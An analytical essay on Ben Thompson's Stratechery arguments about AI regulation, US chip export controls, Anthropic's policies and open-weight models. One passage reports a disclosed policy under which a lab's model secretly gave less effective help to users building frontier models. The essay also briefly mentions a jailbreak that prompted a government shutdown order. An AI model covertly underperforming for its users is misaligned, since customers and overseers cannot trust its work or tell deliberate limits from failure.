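# Ben Thompson's Stratechery analysis of AI regulation, open models and chip controls

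## Who is Ben Thompson, and which policies does he write about?

Ben Thompson is an American business analyst who writes Stratechery, a newsletter on the strategy of technology companies and the effects of technology on society. His subscribers include technology executives and venture capitalists. Since 2022 he has used the newsletter to argue about government policy on artificial intelligence as well as about the companies that sell it. The two American policies he discusses most often are President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which required developers of the largest AI models to report to the government, and the series of export rules, begun in October 2022, that limit China's access to advanced AI chips.

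Thompson has degrees in business and in engineering management from Northwestern University and worked at Microsoft and at Automattic, the company behind WordPress.com. He writes on his *About* page that he started Stratechery in 2013 and made it his full-time job in 2014. The weekly articles are free, and paying subscribers also get three "Daily Updates" a week. Few writers made a living this way at the time. In *Stratechery (with Ben Thompson)* (2022), the hosts of the business-history podcast Acquired credit him with pioneering the model and recall that Substack, now a large newsletter platform, pitched itself to its first investors as "Stratechery-in-a-box". He also co-hosts several podcasts, which are listed in Wikipedia's *Ben Thompson (analyst)*. The most relevant here is Sharp Tech, which he hosts with Andrew Sharp.

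Thompson lived for many years in Taipei, the capital of Taiwan, where the foundry TSMC makes most of the world's advanced chips. He moved back to the United States in 2025. He has also repeatedly interviewed Jensen Huang, the co-founder of the chip designer Nvidia. Huang ran the company until he stepped down in 2026, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026). Nvidia has more money at stake in the export rules than any other American company, so a reader may fairly ask about Thompson's independence. Thompson partly addresses this in his ethics statement, where he writes that no company pays him for an opinion, that he owns no individual stocks in companies he covers (his retirement accounts hold broad baskets of shares that he does not control), and that he has taken no consulting or speaking work from those companies since 2016. The vast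 majority of his income comes from subscriptions. These disclosures concern money, but the statement has no rule about access, and an interview with the head of Nvidia is worth something to a technology newsletter.

### How he reasons about an industry

Thompson developed his method by analyzing media, travel and entertainment companies, years before he wrote much about AI. Its best-known part is Aggregation Theory, from a 2015 essay of that name. In a passage that the newsletter tl;dr sec reproduces, he divides any consumer market into suppliers, distributors and users. Outsize profits go either to a company that monopolizes one of the three or to one that combines two of them so well that rivals cannot match it. Before the internet, combining two of them this way depended on controlling distribution.

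Before the internet, a city newspaper owned the presses and delivery trucks, so writers and local advertisers had to come to it. Online, sending an article to one more reader costs almost nothing, and readers can choose among all the world's publications. Distribution was no longer scarce, and the hard part became winning readers' habits. Google did this by being the best place to look. Publishers then had to make their pages suit Google because readers started there, and every page they added made the search engine more useful and drew more readers. Thompson calls a company in this position an aggregator. Google owns none of the articles and does not need to stop anyone from publishing. Its power comes from the demand side, and depends on the marginal cost of serving another user being close to zero.

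A second idea is about where an industry's profits go. Stratechery's *Aggregation Theory* builds on the "conservation of attractive profits", a principle of the business scholar Clayton Christensen. According to this principle, profits go to companies that integrate parts others cannot easily separate, while competition erodes the margins of companies that make interchangeable parts. Profits move when a newcomer turns the pieces of the old bundle into commodities and integrates at another point in the chain. Hotels, for instance, used to sell a room together with the assurance that it would be clean and safe. Airbnb supplied that assurance separately, through reviews and profiles, so a stranger's spare bedroom could compete with a hotel room. Rooms became more interchangeable, and Airbnb could take a share of every booking because it had both guests' trust and a relationship with them.

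The third idea is that a company gains when its complements, the things people use alongside its product, become cheaper. The programmer Joel Spolsky gave it a well-known formulation in 2002, before Thompson started his newsletter. Microsoft, for example, licensed its operating system to any company that wanted to build personal computers. If a buyer will pay $1,500 for a working computer and the machine costs $1,200, the software can cost at most $300. If competition among manufacturers lowers the machine's price to $900, the software can cost up to $600, even if Microsoft hasn't improved it. A company may therefore have good reason to subsidize its complements or give them away.

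Thompson applies the same reasoning to companies' political positions. He asks which part of the industry a proposed rule would make scarce and who owns that part. This is a good way to identify who stands to gain, but it cannot establish whether the danger the rule addresses is real, since a company may profit from a true warning.

### The executive order of October 2023

Biden signed Executive Order 14110, on the "Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy" development of AI, on October 30, 2023. The order gave instructions to much of the federal government, and section 4.2 set out the duties of frontier labs (Federal Register, 2023). Within 90 days, the Secretary of Commerce had to require reports from any company that was developing, or showed an intent to develop, a potential "dual-use foundation model", meaning a large general-purpose model that could be used to threaten security.

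Each company had to describe its current and planned training runs and how it protected them against sophisticated attackers. It had to state who owned and held the model's weights (the numerical parameters that make up a trained model) and how it guarded them. It also had to report the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model do harm, and what it had done to meet its safety objectives. The National Institute of Standards and Technology was to write guidance for these tests. Until it did, companies had to include the results of any tests they had run on help with biological weapons, the discovery of software vulnerabilities, the use of software to influence events, and a model's ability to copy itself.

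The reporting requirement covered models trained with more than a provisional threshold of 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for a model trained mainly on biological sequence data. Owners of large computing clusters also had to report the location and total capacity of any cluster in a single data center with internal networking of over 100 gigabits per second and a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second. A cluster of exactly that capacity, running nonstop at its maximum, would reach 10^26 operations in about eleven and a half days. The Secretary could change the thresholds after consulting other departments.

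Biden based the reporting duties on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives presidents powers over industry for national defense. Another part of section 4.2 relied on emergency economic powers. It directed the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report any foreign customer who rented computing power to train a large model that could be used for malicious cyber activity. Section 4.2 did not require developers to get a license before training or releasing a model, but Thompson still attacked the order as helping incumbents.

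President Trump rescinded the order on January 20, 2025, the day he took office and less than fifteen months after Biden issued it. Some of its content has since returned in a weaker form. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* finds that certain tasks in Trump's 2026 Executive Order 14409 resemble tasks in Biden's order. The newer order extends voluntary national security oversight of the most advanced models but does not establish formal licensing.

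### The chip controls, 2022 to 2026

The export rules have lasted through two changes of direction. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that licenses sensitive exports, introduced them on October 7, 2022. Its announcement, *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), justified them by citing China's use of advanced chips for weapons, military planning and surveillance.

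The rules required exporters to get a license to send China advanced AI chips or parts for its supercomputers. They also required a license to supply any Chinese factory that made logic chips at 14 or 16 nanometers or below with modern transistor designs, or memory chips beyond stated limits. The Bureau would presume denial for Chinese-owned factories, meaning it would refuse an application unless there was a strong reason to grant it. The rules also covered certain products made outside the United States, which is how they bind TSMC, a Taiwanese company that uses American equipment.

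The 2022 rule restricted a chip only if it exceeded limits on both computing speed and the speed at which it exchanged data with other chips. Nvidia responded by legally building versions for China with slower connections, the A800 and H800. But the Bureau concluded that such chips offered "nearly comparable" capability for training AI models, according to a 2023 analysis of the rules by CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University.

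On October 17, 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security announced that it was closing the gap by replacing the connection test with one for "performance density" (*Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors*, 2023). A chip's total processing performance is the number of trillions of operations it can do each second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Dividing that score by the chip's area in square millimeters gives its density. A data center chip now needed a regular license if it scored 4,800 or more, or if it scored at least 1,600 with a density of at least 5.92. According to CSET, the second test was meant to stop buyers from combining many weaker chips. Simply lowering the threshold to 1,600 would also have caught gaming chips and discontinued products, which the density test separates from newer, more efficient designs. Export Compliance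 Daily reported at the time that officials said the new test would catch the A800 and H800.

The 2023 package also required a license for sales to Chinese companies' subsidiaries anywhere in the world. The government told foundries to investigate any order for a chip with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory. Chinese companies could still rent time on restricted chips from cloud providers. CSET expected the government to turn to this gap within a year, but it took three.

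In January 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration issued much broader controls. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* extended licensing for advanced chips across the world, sorted countries into tiers, and controlled the export of model weights for the first time. The weights rule applied only to certain advanced closed models, not to open-weight ones. The trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg told its clients that exporters had until May 15 to comply with most of the framework. In May, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the framework, though it remained in the regulations for another year and a half.

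The new administration had meanwhile tightened the controls on China. Nvidia's next chip for that market, the H20, fell below the 2023 limits, but on April 9, 2025, the government told the company that it would need a license to export it. Nvidia (2025) reported a $4.5 billion charge for unsold stock and purchase commitments. It had sold $4.6 billion worth of H20s earlier that quarter and could not ship another $2.5 billion. In August the government granted some licenses, but they brought in only about $60 million in revenue, according to Nvidia's annual report of February 2026.

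The Bureau made a larger concession on January 15, 2026, for the H200, a far stronger chip than the H20. Under the rule in the Federal Register (2026), it would judge each license application for chips of this class on its merits instead of presuming denial. An exporter had to certify that American customers would face no delays and that it would ship no more than half as much of the product to China as it had shipped to users in the United States. An independent American laboratory had to test the chips before export, and the buyer had to screen its customers so that no prohibited party could use the chips remotely. In February the government licensed small quantities of H200s for particular Chinese customers, but Nvidia had earned nothing from them by the time of its annual report. The forecast that Nvidia filed on November 17 assumed no revenue from data center computing chips in China,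 according to the summary in secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026).

That same week the government finally acted on renting, with a rule that took effect on November 19. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), dated November 15, presented the rule as a way to stop Chinese companies from using data centers in third countries to get around the limits on shipments. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's client alert, explains how it works. An exporter needs a license if it knows that advanced chips will go into a data center that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China or another country under an American arms embargo. "Significant" means a combined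 processing score above 12 million. An H200 scores roughly 15,800, so the threshold is about 760 of them. An operator cannot avoid it by spreading the work over several linked sites.

The rule also requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, where the government sees a risk of diversion. Qualifying American-owned customers are exempt. The rule removes most of the diffusion rule, including the control on model weights. Data centers that already serve Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a license. Morrison Foerster thinks some of the Bureau's claims about whether earlier rentals were legal are open to dispute. The Bureau is taking public comments until January 19, 2027.

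## Why does he think AI safety rules serve the leading labs?

Thompson first made this argument at length in Stratechery's *Attenuating Innovation (AI)* (November 2023), published the week Biden signed the executive order. He blamed the order on "some of the most cynical attempts at regulatory capture" that the technology industry had seen. Regulatory capture happens when companies shape the rules meant to restrain them and gain from the result.

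### The argument of 2023

The essay opens with Bill Gates as an example of an unreliable source. In 2019 Gates blamed the government's antitrust case for Microsoft's failure in mobile phones and said the company had missed its chance by three months. Thompson replies that Microsoft released its first operating system for pocket devices in 2000, eight years before the first Android phone. He thinks Microsoft lost because Gates saw the phone as an accessory to the PC. Gates had an obvious reason to prefer the antitrust explanation, and Thompson concludes that one should always examine the motives of a self-interested speaker.

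In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Gregory Allen, a policy analyst, told Thompson in an interview that the statement had an enormous effect in Washington. Thompson counted the signatories from each of seven companies and compared the counts with the companies' market positions.

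| Company | Signatories | Position, as Thompson saw it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 30, including Sam Altman | In the lead and earning real revenue |
| Anthropic | 15, including Dario Amodei | Second, with deals with Google and Amazon |
| Google | 81, including Demis Hassabis | Strong technology, but slow to release it |
| Microsoft | 7, including Kevin Scott | Making money, but with OpenAI's models |
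| Meta | 2 junior employees | Releasing its models openly |
| Apple, Amazon | None | Waiting for the market to come to them |

Thompson thought that the number and seniority of signatories roughly tracked commercial success. He argued that if regulation locks in incumbents, it is notable that the early winners were doing the most to alarm Washington. He added that they were apparently not concerned enough to stop their work.

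Thompson offers little support for the premise about incumbents. He wrote that companies could exceed the order's limits on model size if they were "registered and approved", a process that suits large firms. But the order had no approval step, and Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, replied that it mostly required reports. Large companies can more easily afford to file those reports. Outside biology, though, the computing threshold exempted any startup that could not afford an enormous training run, so the burden would have fallen on the leading labs. To show regulatory capture, Thompson would need to argue that the reports were a first step toward licensing.

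Thompson's second argument is about timing and does not depend on anyone's motives. At a conference in 2007, the journalist Walt Mossberg asked Bill Gates and Steve Jobs what a pocket device would do in five years. Gates listed functions he expected to merge, such as navigation, payments and video. Jobs said he didn't know, because five years earlier he would not have expected maps on a phone. He added that people invent things constantly and the art is in editing. Thompson concluded from this answer that regulation is "a blunt instrument best applied after the invention, like an editor". He thought Biden's officials were acting like Gates by assuming they knew what AI would be used for. He also pointed out that IBM was the only technology company among the ten most valuable in 1991 and that the industry then grew with little major regulation, though he did not claim that the light regulation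 caused the growth.

The editor's rule works well for harms that people can see and reverse. The signatories were warning about extinction, which nobody could reverse. In applying the rule to AI, Thompson assumed either that they were wrong about the danger or that it was small enough to accept, and in 2023 he did not argue for either at length.

### What the signatory count can show

The economist Samuel Hammond offered a different explanation for the same pattern. People who believed early that larger models would keep becoming more capable had reason both to build them and to fear them. So a company could be in the lead and have staff on the list because of that belief, without any plan to capture a regulator.

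The count fits both explanations, since both predict many signatures from OpenAI and Anthropic and few from Apple. The academics are more informative, but Thompson left them out of his tally. Many professors signed, including Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two of the founders of modern AI research. Some academics have ties to companies, but most had no market share to protect. Hammond's explanation easily covers them, but Thompson would have to add another motive to explain why they signed.

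Raw totals are also a problem because Google, which had the most signatories, employed far more people than OpenAI or Anthropic. Thompson attributed its 81 signatories to a different motive, a wish to slow down a market in which its business model was holding it back. Microsoft had only seven, although he had judged it best placed to profit from the first wave, and he attributed the low number to its dependence on OpenAI. If leaders sign to protect a lead and laggards sign to gain time, almost any distribution of signatures would fit the theory.

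The labs' continued building is also weak evidence. A company that expects its rivals to build the same thing may conclude that it would only lose influence by stopping alone. This belief is convenient for the company, but people can hold it sincerely.

### Sincere belief as a license

By 2026 Thompson had come to accept that at least one lab was sincere. In April, Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, a model it considered too dangerous to release publicly because of its hacking ability. Thompson saw reasons for skepticism, according to a summary on Stratechery, but thought that if Anthropic was right, this raised "even deeper concerns". In June the company released Fable 5, a version of Mythos with safeguards. In *Anthropic's Safety Superpower* (June 15), he accepted that the model probably was better at finding and exploiting security flaws and that the cautious rollout had been justified.

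Thompson's explanation of Anthropic had changed accordingly. Its founders left OpenAI because they thought it took safety too lightly. He argues that they believe only they are worried enough about superintelligence, and that this belief lets them justify actions outsiders would call self-serving. He compares the company to Apple, which presents every decision that benefits Apple as good for its users and is often right. He writes, "I respect this alignment, and I fear it."

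One of his examples is Anthropic's announcement that it would keep data from all use of Fable for 30 days, even for business customers whose plans had promised no retention. Anthropic said it needed the records to prevent jailbreaks (ways around a model's safeguards) and would not train on them. Thompson objected that nothing guaranteed this, since Anthropic could have stored the data with a third party but didn't. Records of real use are among the most valuable material for improving a model, and he expected the company to start training on them if few customers quit.

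His other example is a hidden limit on helping rivals. Anthropic disclosed in Fable's system card, the document published with the model, that Fable would give less effective help to people trying to build frontier models, and that users would not see when this happened. The company could do this by altering the user's prompt, steering the model's internal activity or making small adjustments to its parameters. It estimated that the limit would affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organizations, and said it wanted to avoid speeding up developers who might lack comparable safeguards. After protests, Anthropic changed the policy to send such requests to an older model, Opus 4.8, and tell the user.

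Thompson concluded that Anthropic does not think anyone else should build frontier models, and that its leadership "effectively wants to have power over everything and everyone". That is a lot to conclude from a restriction on 0.03% of traffic. Many companies forbid customers to use a product to build a competing one, as Anthropic's terms already did. The secrecy is more serious. Customers could not have known whether the model was failing at a task or being deliberately limited, and the policy showed that Anthropic was able and willing to alter its product without telling them.

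Thompson was alarmed by the retention policy in June, but he reported in September that customers had pushed back, use of Fable had stayed relatively low, and Anthropic had dropped the requirement with Fable 5.1. Competition restrained the company without a regulator, which fits his general outlook better than his earlier alarm did.

In 2023 Thompson accused the labs of seeking favorable rules from the government. In June 2026 he described a lab writing its own rules and enforcing them through its product, so his argument is no longer quite about regulatory capture. Once he grants that the belief is sincere, he has to judge each policy on its merits. He also exaggerates when he writes that every such change "happens to be great for business", because Anthropic's dispute with the military earlier that year put its business at risk.

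### The case against slowing down

In September 2026 Amodei published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", calling for slower development of the most capable models. Thompson (2026), in *Frontier Overhangs*, again accepts that the motive is concern about safety, but argues that a slowdown would also solve several business problems. He calls these problems overhangs, by which he means gaps that have opened because models are improving so quickly.

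The capability overhang is that models are already good enough for many customers, who will no longer accept whatever terms come with the best one. He cites the reaction to Fable's data policy as evidence. The product overhang is that OpenAI and Anthropic have not yet turned their models into products that people would find hard to leave. Meta's personal agent Muse, the best he had tried, runs on a model behind the frontier. The pricing overhang comes from a shortage of computing power, which lets the labs charge high prices and gives cheaper rivals an opening. If the labs used less of their computing power for research, they could serve more customers at lower prices.

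The capital overhang is the need for revenue to catch up with training costs before investors run out of money. Thompson first wrote that Anthropic would be fine if it didn't have to pay for training, then added a correction saying he had been told the company was profitable even with training included. If so, Anthropic has much less of this motive than he supposed.

Thompson uses the safety overhang to object to the proposed slowdown itself. He argues that attackers can already use capable models, while defenders need better ones before they can trust them to repair software automatically. A slowdown would therefore prolong the attackers' advantage. The last overhang is competition, which he calls "probably the overhang that matters most of all". Amodei asked for a slowdown when OpenAI had taken the lead for the first time in a while.

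Thompson adds that the labs are free to slow themselves down, and that their refusal reflects personal rivalry. But his later account of their finances suggests a simpler reason. *AI on the Ballot* (Thompson, 2026) explains that competition with the other labs determines how much each one spends on research. A lab that slows down alone falls behind, but if they all slow down, they all save money. A common rule is therefore profitable, as Thompson says. A lab that sincerely feared the technology would also ask for a common rule, because stopping by itself would leave it behind.

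The political communication scholar David Karpf is as suspicious of Amodei's self-interest as Thompson is, but he reaches the opposite conclusion about government regulation. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) notes that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's stock market listing. Amodei had compared outside monitoring of Anthropic to banking supervision, and Karpf replies that bank regulators are effective only because the government backs them with serious penalties. He argues that if the industry cannot restrain itself, someone else must.

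Thompson's deciding objection to AI regulation is about freedom. In his September 14 update, quoted by the software developer Manton Reece (2026), he calls the idea of a national or global regulatory regime on intelligence deeply off-putting. He would "rather roll the dice and bet on humans figuring it out", because he thinks living freely matters as well as surviving. A week later he illustrated the point with New Hampshire's state motto, "Live Free or Die". This disagreement is partly about values, so evidence about the labs' motives could not resolve it. He also blames the case for slowing down on a philosophy that gives people who may someday exist the same moral weight as people alive now. But extinction would kill everyone now living, so one can favor caution without accepting that philosophy.

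On November 30, Amodei announced in "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2" that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. The delay is short, but Thompson had said the labs would not slow themselves down. He does not seem to have responded in writing. *AI*, the Stratechery index of his pieces on the subject, lists nothing through December 3 that mentions the delay in its title or summary. The December 4 episode of Sharp Tech lists Anthropic among the topics of listeners' questions.

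By then Thompson had found a slowdown that nobody had designed to benefit the labs. Opposition to data centers was prominent in the November elections, and local measures against them won almost everywhere. He thinks voters are now setting the pace of frontier AI development themselves, and that this is "great for the frontier labs' financial outlook", even though it also makes it harder for the labs to build their own computing capacity. He grants that people may have needed the break. His own example shows that who benefits from a policy is a poor guide to who caused it.

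Thompson also expects the Democrats who won those elections to pass laws that favor the labs over open models. The best support for this worry is a leaked bill that Anthropic drafted. It shows what rules the company wants, which makes it much better evidence of attempted capture than a count of signatures. Mowshowitz (2026), who takes the dangers of AI far more seriously than Thompson does, discussed the bill in October in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. He judged it stronger in some ways than the proposal it was based on and weaker in others. He did not think it was clearly better than passing nothing, because it would have overridden so much state law.

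### Who should control a lab?

If the labs should not write the rules, it matters how much power Thompson would give the state. He addressed this in March 2026, during a standoff between Anthropic and the Department of War. The department wanted to use Anthropic's model, Claude, for any lawful purpose, while the company insisted on tighter limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. In *Anthropic and Alignment*, Thompson wrote that the company's concerns were legitimate but that its position was intolerable.

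He began from Amodei's claim that AI may come to rival the power of states. No government would let a private company dictate how its military used nuclear weapons, and the United States would have an incentive to destroy a company that tried. Unlike Congress and the president, Amodei was not elected. Thompson concluded that either Anthropic would accept a subordinate position and leave final decisions about the use of its models to Congress and the president, or the government would destroy the company or remove Amodei. He repeated the prediction in an interview that month, saying that private control of such decisions would be "intolerable to those with power", according to a machine transcript published by StationLM.

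The essay drew strong criticism. Matt Birchler, who writes the blog Birchtree, described it as an entire post about why it was good for the department to make a private company do whatever the government wants. Nilay Patel, the editor of The Verge, and Dean Ball also criticized it. Ball's opposition is hard to attribute to party loyalty, because EconTalk (2026) introduced him as the main staff drafter of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan.

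Thompson responded the next day that he had been analyzing the situation, not endorsing the government's conduct. Soon afterward, according to his summary of a later update, Thompson stressed the importance of finding a compromise. His clarification accurately describes the part of the essay that predicts how states behave. But the point about elections concerns who ought to decide, and it favors the government, so Birchler's reading was reasonable.

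The choice between submission and destruction also leaves out what usually happens when a negotiation fails: the buyer goes to another supplier. And if AI is comparable to nuclear weapons, the argument applies equally to OpenAI and Google, yet the government threatened only Anthropic.

### One standard for two administrations?

Three months later, on June 12, the government cited national security and ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic could comply only by shutting off both models for everyone. The government apparently acted because of a jailbreak reported by Amazon, an investor in Anthropic. Anthropic said the demonstration it reviewed had found only a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could also find.

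This was a far stronger intervention than Biden's order, which had asked for reports. In *fable 5*, a page on the technology blog Techdirt, Masnick (2026) accused venture capitalists of cheering when Trump shut down powerful models, after they had warned that Biden would do so. Thompson did not cheer, but his first response was mild. On June 15 he wrote that too many facts were in dispute for him to add much, and that he had already explained why such a conflict was inevitable. To people who said Mythos was not powerful enough to justify the order, he replied that a later model would be. Two days later, he summarized his position by saying that the administration was "very likely wrong about Fable", but that this was "ultimately Anthropic's responsibility".

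His criticism hardened in July, when he called the administration's response "panicked" and "wrong-headed" in Thompson and Sharp's *2026.46* (2026), a Stratechery digest. He thought the response had encouraged Anthropic's belief that only Anthropic can be trusted with powerful AI, and objected that the administration's restrictions kept defenders from using the best American models for cybersecurity.

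Thompson answered Biden's order within days in a full article, but he seems to have been much less interested in Trump's voluntary oversight order of June 2. He lists no AI piece from May 21 to June 10 with Trump's order in its title or summary, although he may have mentioned it elsewhere. This is only weak evidence of a double standard, because a critic of regulation has less to object to in a voluntary scheme.

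The Fable case is a better test. He passes it on the final verdict, because he condemned both administrations' actions, but he assigned blame less evenly. In 2023 he blamed Biden's officials and called them arrogant for trying to direct a technology that few of them understood. In June 2026 he treated the Trump administration's conduct as something Anthropic should have foreseen and managed. He could have excused Biden in the same way, since Allen had told him that Washington was reacting to executives who compared their own technology to nuclear weapons.

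The editor's rule provides a partial defense, because Fable was already on the market and someone had found a way around its safeguards, whereas Biden's order was meant to address dangers before they appeared. That difference could justify some intervention after release, but it does not explain why a company should be held responsible for an intervention that Thompson thinks was a mistake.

Thompson's views also conflict in a deeper way, unrelated to party. In March, he wanted elected officials to have the final say over how AI is used, but in September he preferred to risk catastrophe rather than accept a national regulator. If Congress established one, Anthropic would have to obey it under his March position, yet he would oppose it under his September position, however democratically it was created.

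## Why does he defend open models?

Thompson relies on competition to restrain the leading AI companies, because he thinks neither the labs nor a national regulator should control AI. Open-weight models are an important part of that competition, in his view, because no lab can cut off a customer who runs a model on their own computers. His case was first economic, and since July 2026 it has also rested heavily on cybersecurity.

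### From Meta to DeepSeek

Meta was already releasing its models openly when Thompson attacked Biden's order in 2023, and his reasoning about complements explains why this suited the company. Meta makes its money from advertising. Cheap models improve its products no matter who trains them, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic lose revenue when customers find a free substitute. In January 2025 the Chinese lab DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that could solve math and coding problems about as well as OpenAI's o1. Thompson wrote that Meta was the biggest winner, because inference costs had been a large obstacle to its plans.

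He also made a political argument for open models, saying he wanted "more AIs in the world, not an unaccountable board ruling all of us". In 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2, an early language model, because it was concerned that people would use it to produce deceptive or abusive text. Thompson called this arrogant and futile, because six years later anyone could download a far better model. But OpenAI had acknowledged at the time that others could reproduce GPT-2, and said it wanted to give researchers more time to discuss the implications, which a temporary delay can do.

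DeepSeek's release of R1 better supports a narrower argument, that keeping a model closed prevents very little misuse once anyone can download one at least as strong. After R1, safety was no longer a good reason to keep equal or weaker models closed. The argument doesn't cover a model stronger than everything already available, which is the case that most worries the leading labs.

### Free to download, but not to run

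In July 2026 the Chinese startup Moonshot announced Kimi K3, an open-weight model close to the best American ones, which alarmed Wall Street and Washington. Thompson replied in Stratechery's *Who’s Afraid of Chinese Models?* that the American labs had much less to fear than they thought. A company that downloads the weights avoids the cost of research, which is fixed regardless of revenue. It still has to pay for inference, and that cost grows with use. If each dollar of revenue takes 50 cents of computing, $100 million of revenue costs $50 million to serve, whoever trained the model.

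Aggregation Theory depends on marginal costs being close to zero. Thompson thinks AI has made marginal costs significant again, so here he uses the older economics of commodities.

Thompson starts with prices. Moonshot charged $3 per million input tokens (fragments of text) and $15 per million output tokens for Kimi, while OpenAI charged $5 and $30 for Sol. Kimi costs about half as much per token, but it may not be cheaper per job, because reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer and some need more steps than others. If Kimi takes two million output tokens to do a job that Sol finishes in one million, the output costs $30 either way. That ratio is hypothetical. Thompson gives no figure and mentions only a report that Kimi uses "significantly more tokens".

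He concludes that correct answers are increasingly a commodity, even though tokens are not. If several models can build the same simple app, the buyer has little reason to care which one did. The seller cares about the cost of producing the answer, which depends on how much memory the model occupies, how much computation each token takes, how many tokens the model needs, and how efficiently the provider groups requests.

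In a commodity market every seller gets the same price, so a seller's profit depends on its costs. Thompson imagines three suppliers that can each produce ten units, and buyers who want 25 units at $20.

| Supplier | Cost per unit | Units sold at $20 | Total profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $10 | 10 | $100 |
| B | $15 | 10 | $50 |
| C | $20 | 5 | $0 |

The price settles at $20 because buyers need some of C's output and C cannot sell for less than its cost. C has nothing left to repay debt or fund research, so it eventually fails. Thompson expects Anthropic and OpenAI to be in A's position because they serve models at enormous scale and use tokens efficiently. They also reach each level of capability months before their rivals, which gives them time to make it cheaper to provide.

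He says this market does not exist yet. Computing power is so scarce that the labs can charge far more than their costs, and Chinese models seem cheap by comparison. A Financial Times report he quoted in September supports his point about the labs' prices. According to the passage in Thompson and Sharp, Anthropic's gross margins were above 80 percent before payments to distribution partners and the cost of training. A company with that margin could halve its prices and still have a gross margin of about 60 percent.

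Thompson writes that he "highly" doubts Chinese models are cheaper to serve, but he gives no data on their costs. His example also leaves out the new companies that free weights allow into the market. Suppose a cloud company that paid nothing for its model joins and can produce ten units at $12 each. The price can fall to $15, as long as buyers want no more than 30 units at that price. C drops out and B breaks even. A still has the lowest costs, but its profit falls from $100 to $50, and it must pay for its research out of that. So the labs could have the lowest costs, as Thompson believes, and still be unable to afford to develop the next model.

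Thompson himself sees reasons for the labs to worry about open models. Whoever runs a model collects data that can improve the next one, and companies that run open models keep that data. Good open models also help software companies such as Microsoft keep customers the labs want. Still, he forecasts that inference revenue will grow much faster than training costs, which would let the labs prosper at lower prices.

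He has also changed his mind about who benefits. In January 2025 he said DeepSeek had the superior cost structure and Anthropic was probably the biggest loser. He thought the high margins at OpenAI and Anthropic were going away. Twenty months later Anthropic's margins were above 80 percent. The economic principle was the same in both essays, so the principle alone was not enough to predict which company would win.

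By November he was less sure that AI would become a commodity. After voters backed limits on data centers, he thought a long shortage of computing power was just as likely. During a shortage, he argued, it makes little sense to use computing power on less efficient Chinese models. But he also saw a case for small open models, because expensive computing gives customers more reason to use them for any job that doesn't need a large model.

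### Why China gives its models away

Thompson argues that China supports open models to make AI cheap, because AI complements the goods China sells. China dominates manufacturing and leads in areas such as robotics, so widely available AI makes its products more valuable, much as cheap PCs made Microsoft's operating system more valuable. In a speech that July, Xi Jinping encouraged open source and described AI as "moving from the digital world into the physical world". Free models also weaken the American labs and strengthen countries opposed to the United States.

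This is a plausible account of why Beijing approves, but the companies have their own reasons. In an interview that Thompson quoted in 2025, DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, said the company loses nothing by publishing and wins respect, which helps it attract talented people. Alibaba stopped releasing the weights of its best models earlier in 2026, then said it would soon release those of Qwen3.8 Max. Thompson suspects that Xi's speech prompted the reversal. If he is right, American companies are building on models whose release depends on one government's policy, which is a good reason to want an alternative.

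### The distillation proposal

Thompson thinks American open models are at a disadvantage because of distillation, in which a lab uses a stronger model as a teacher. In his view, distillation gives Chinese labs a big advantage, though it doesn't explain all of China's success. Much recent progress has come from reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and learns from its score. A lab would normally have to build those tasks from scratch, but distillation can save much of that work.

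Anthropic and OpenAI forbid distillation of their models in their terms of service. American companies comply, so some of them learn from Chinese models instead. Thompson's example is Thinking Machines, which relied on Chinese models to get reinforcement learning started for its own open-weight release. He calls this "distilling the distillation", since the company gets the American labs' knowledge through the Chinese models.

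He proposes a law declaring that collecting data to train models is fair use, meaning that copyright does not forbid it. The law would also bar terms of service that prohibit distillation, at least where the customer is an American company. The labs would gain protection from copyright claims, and in return they would have to let others train models on their models' outputs. Thompson finds this fair because the labs built those models from the writing of everyone on the internet. "Who is exactly being wronged here?" he asks. A writer who objected to the original scraping might answer that the law wrongs writers, because it lets labs use their work without permission and then lets other companies learn from the resulting models.

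Allowing distillation could weaken the labs' incentive to invest. Thompson made this point himself in 2025, when he wrote that the leading labs were paying the whole cost of developing frontier models "while everyone else is free-riding on their investment". He now answers that the labs will be fine, and that a ban is nearly impossible to enforce because distilling a model just means asking it questions. But if permission to distill helps American open models enough to close the gap, it must also reduce the labs' sales. A lab may recover its costs if it can sell a new capability for six months before copies appear, but it might not if it has only six weeks.

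The proposal would void a clause in a contract, but the labs could still respond by limiting how many questions a customer may ask or by keeping their strongest models for internal use. If they did, everyone else would have less to learn from than they do now.

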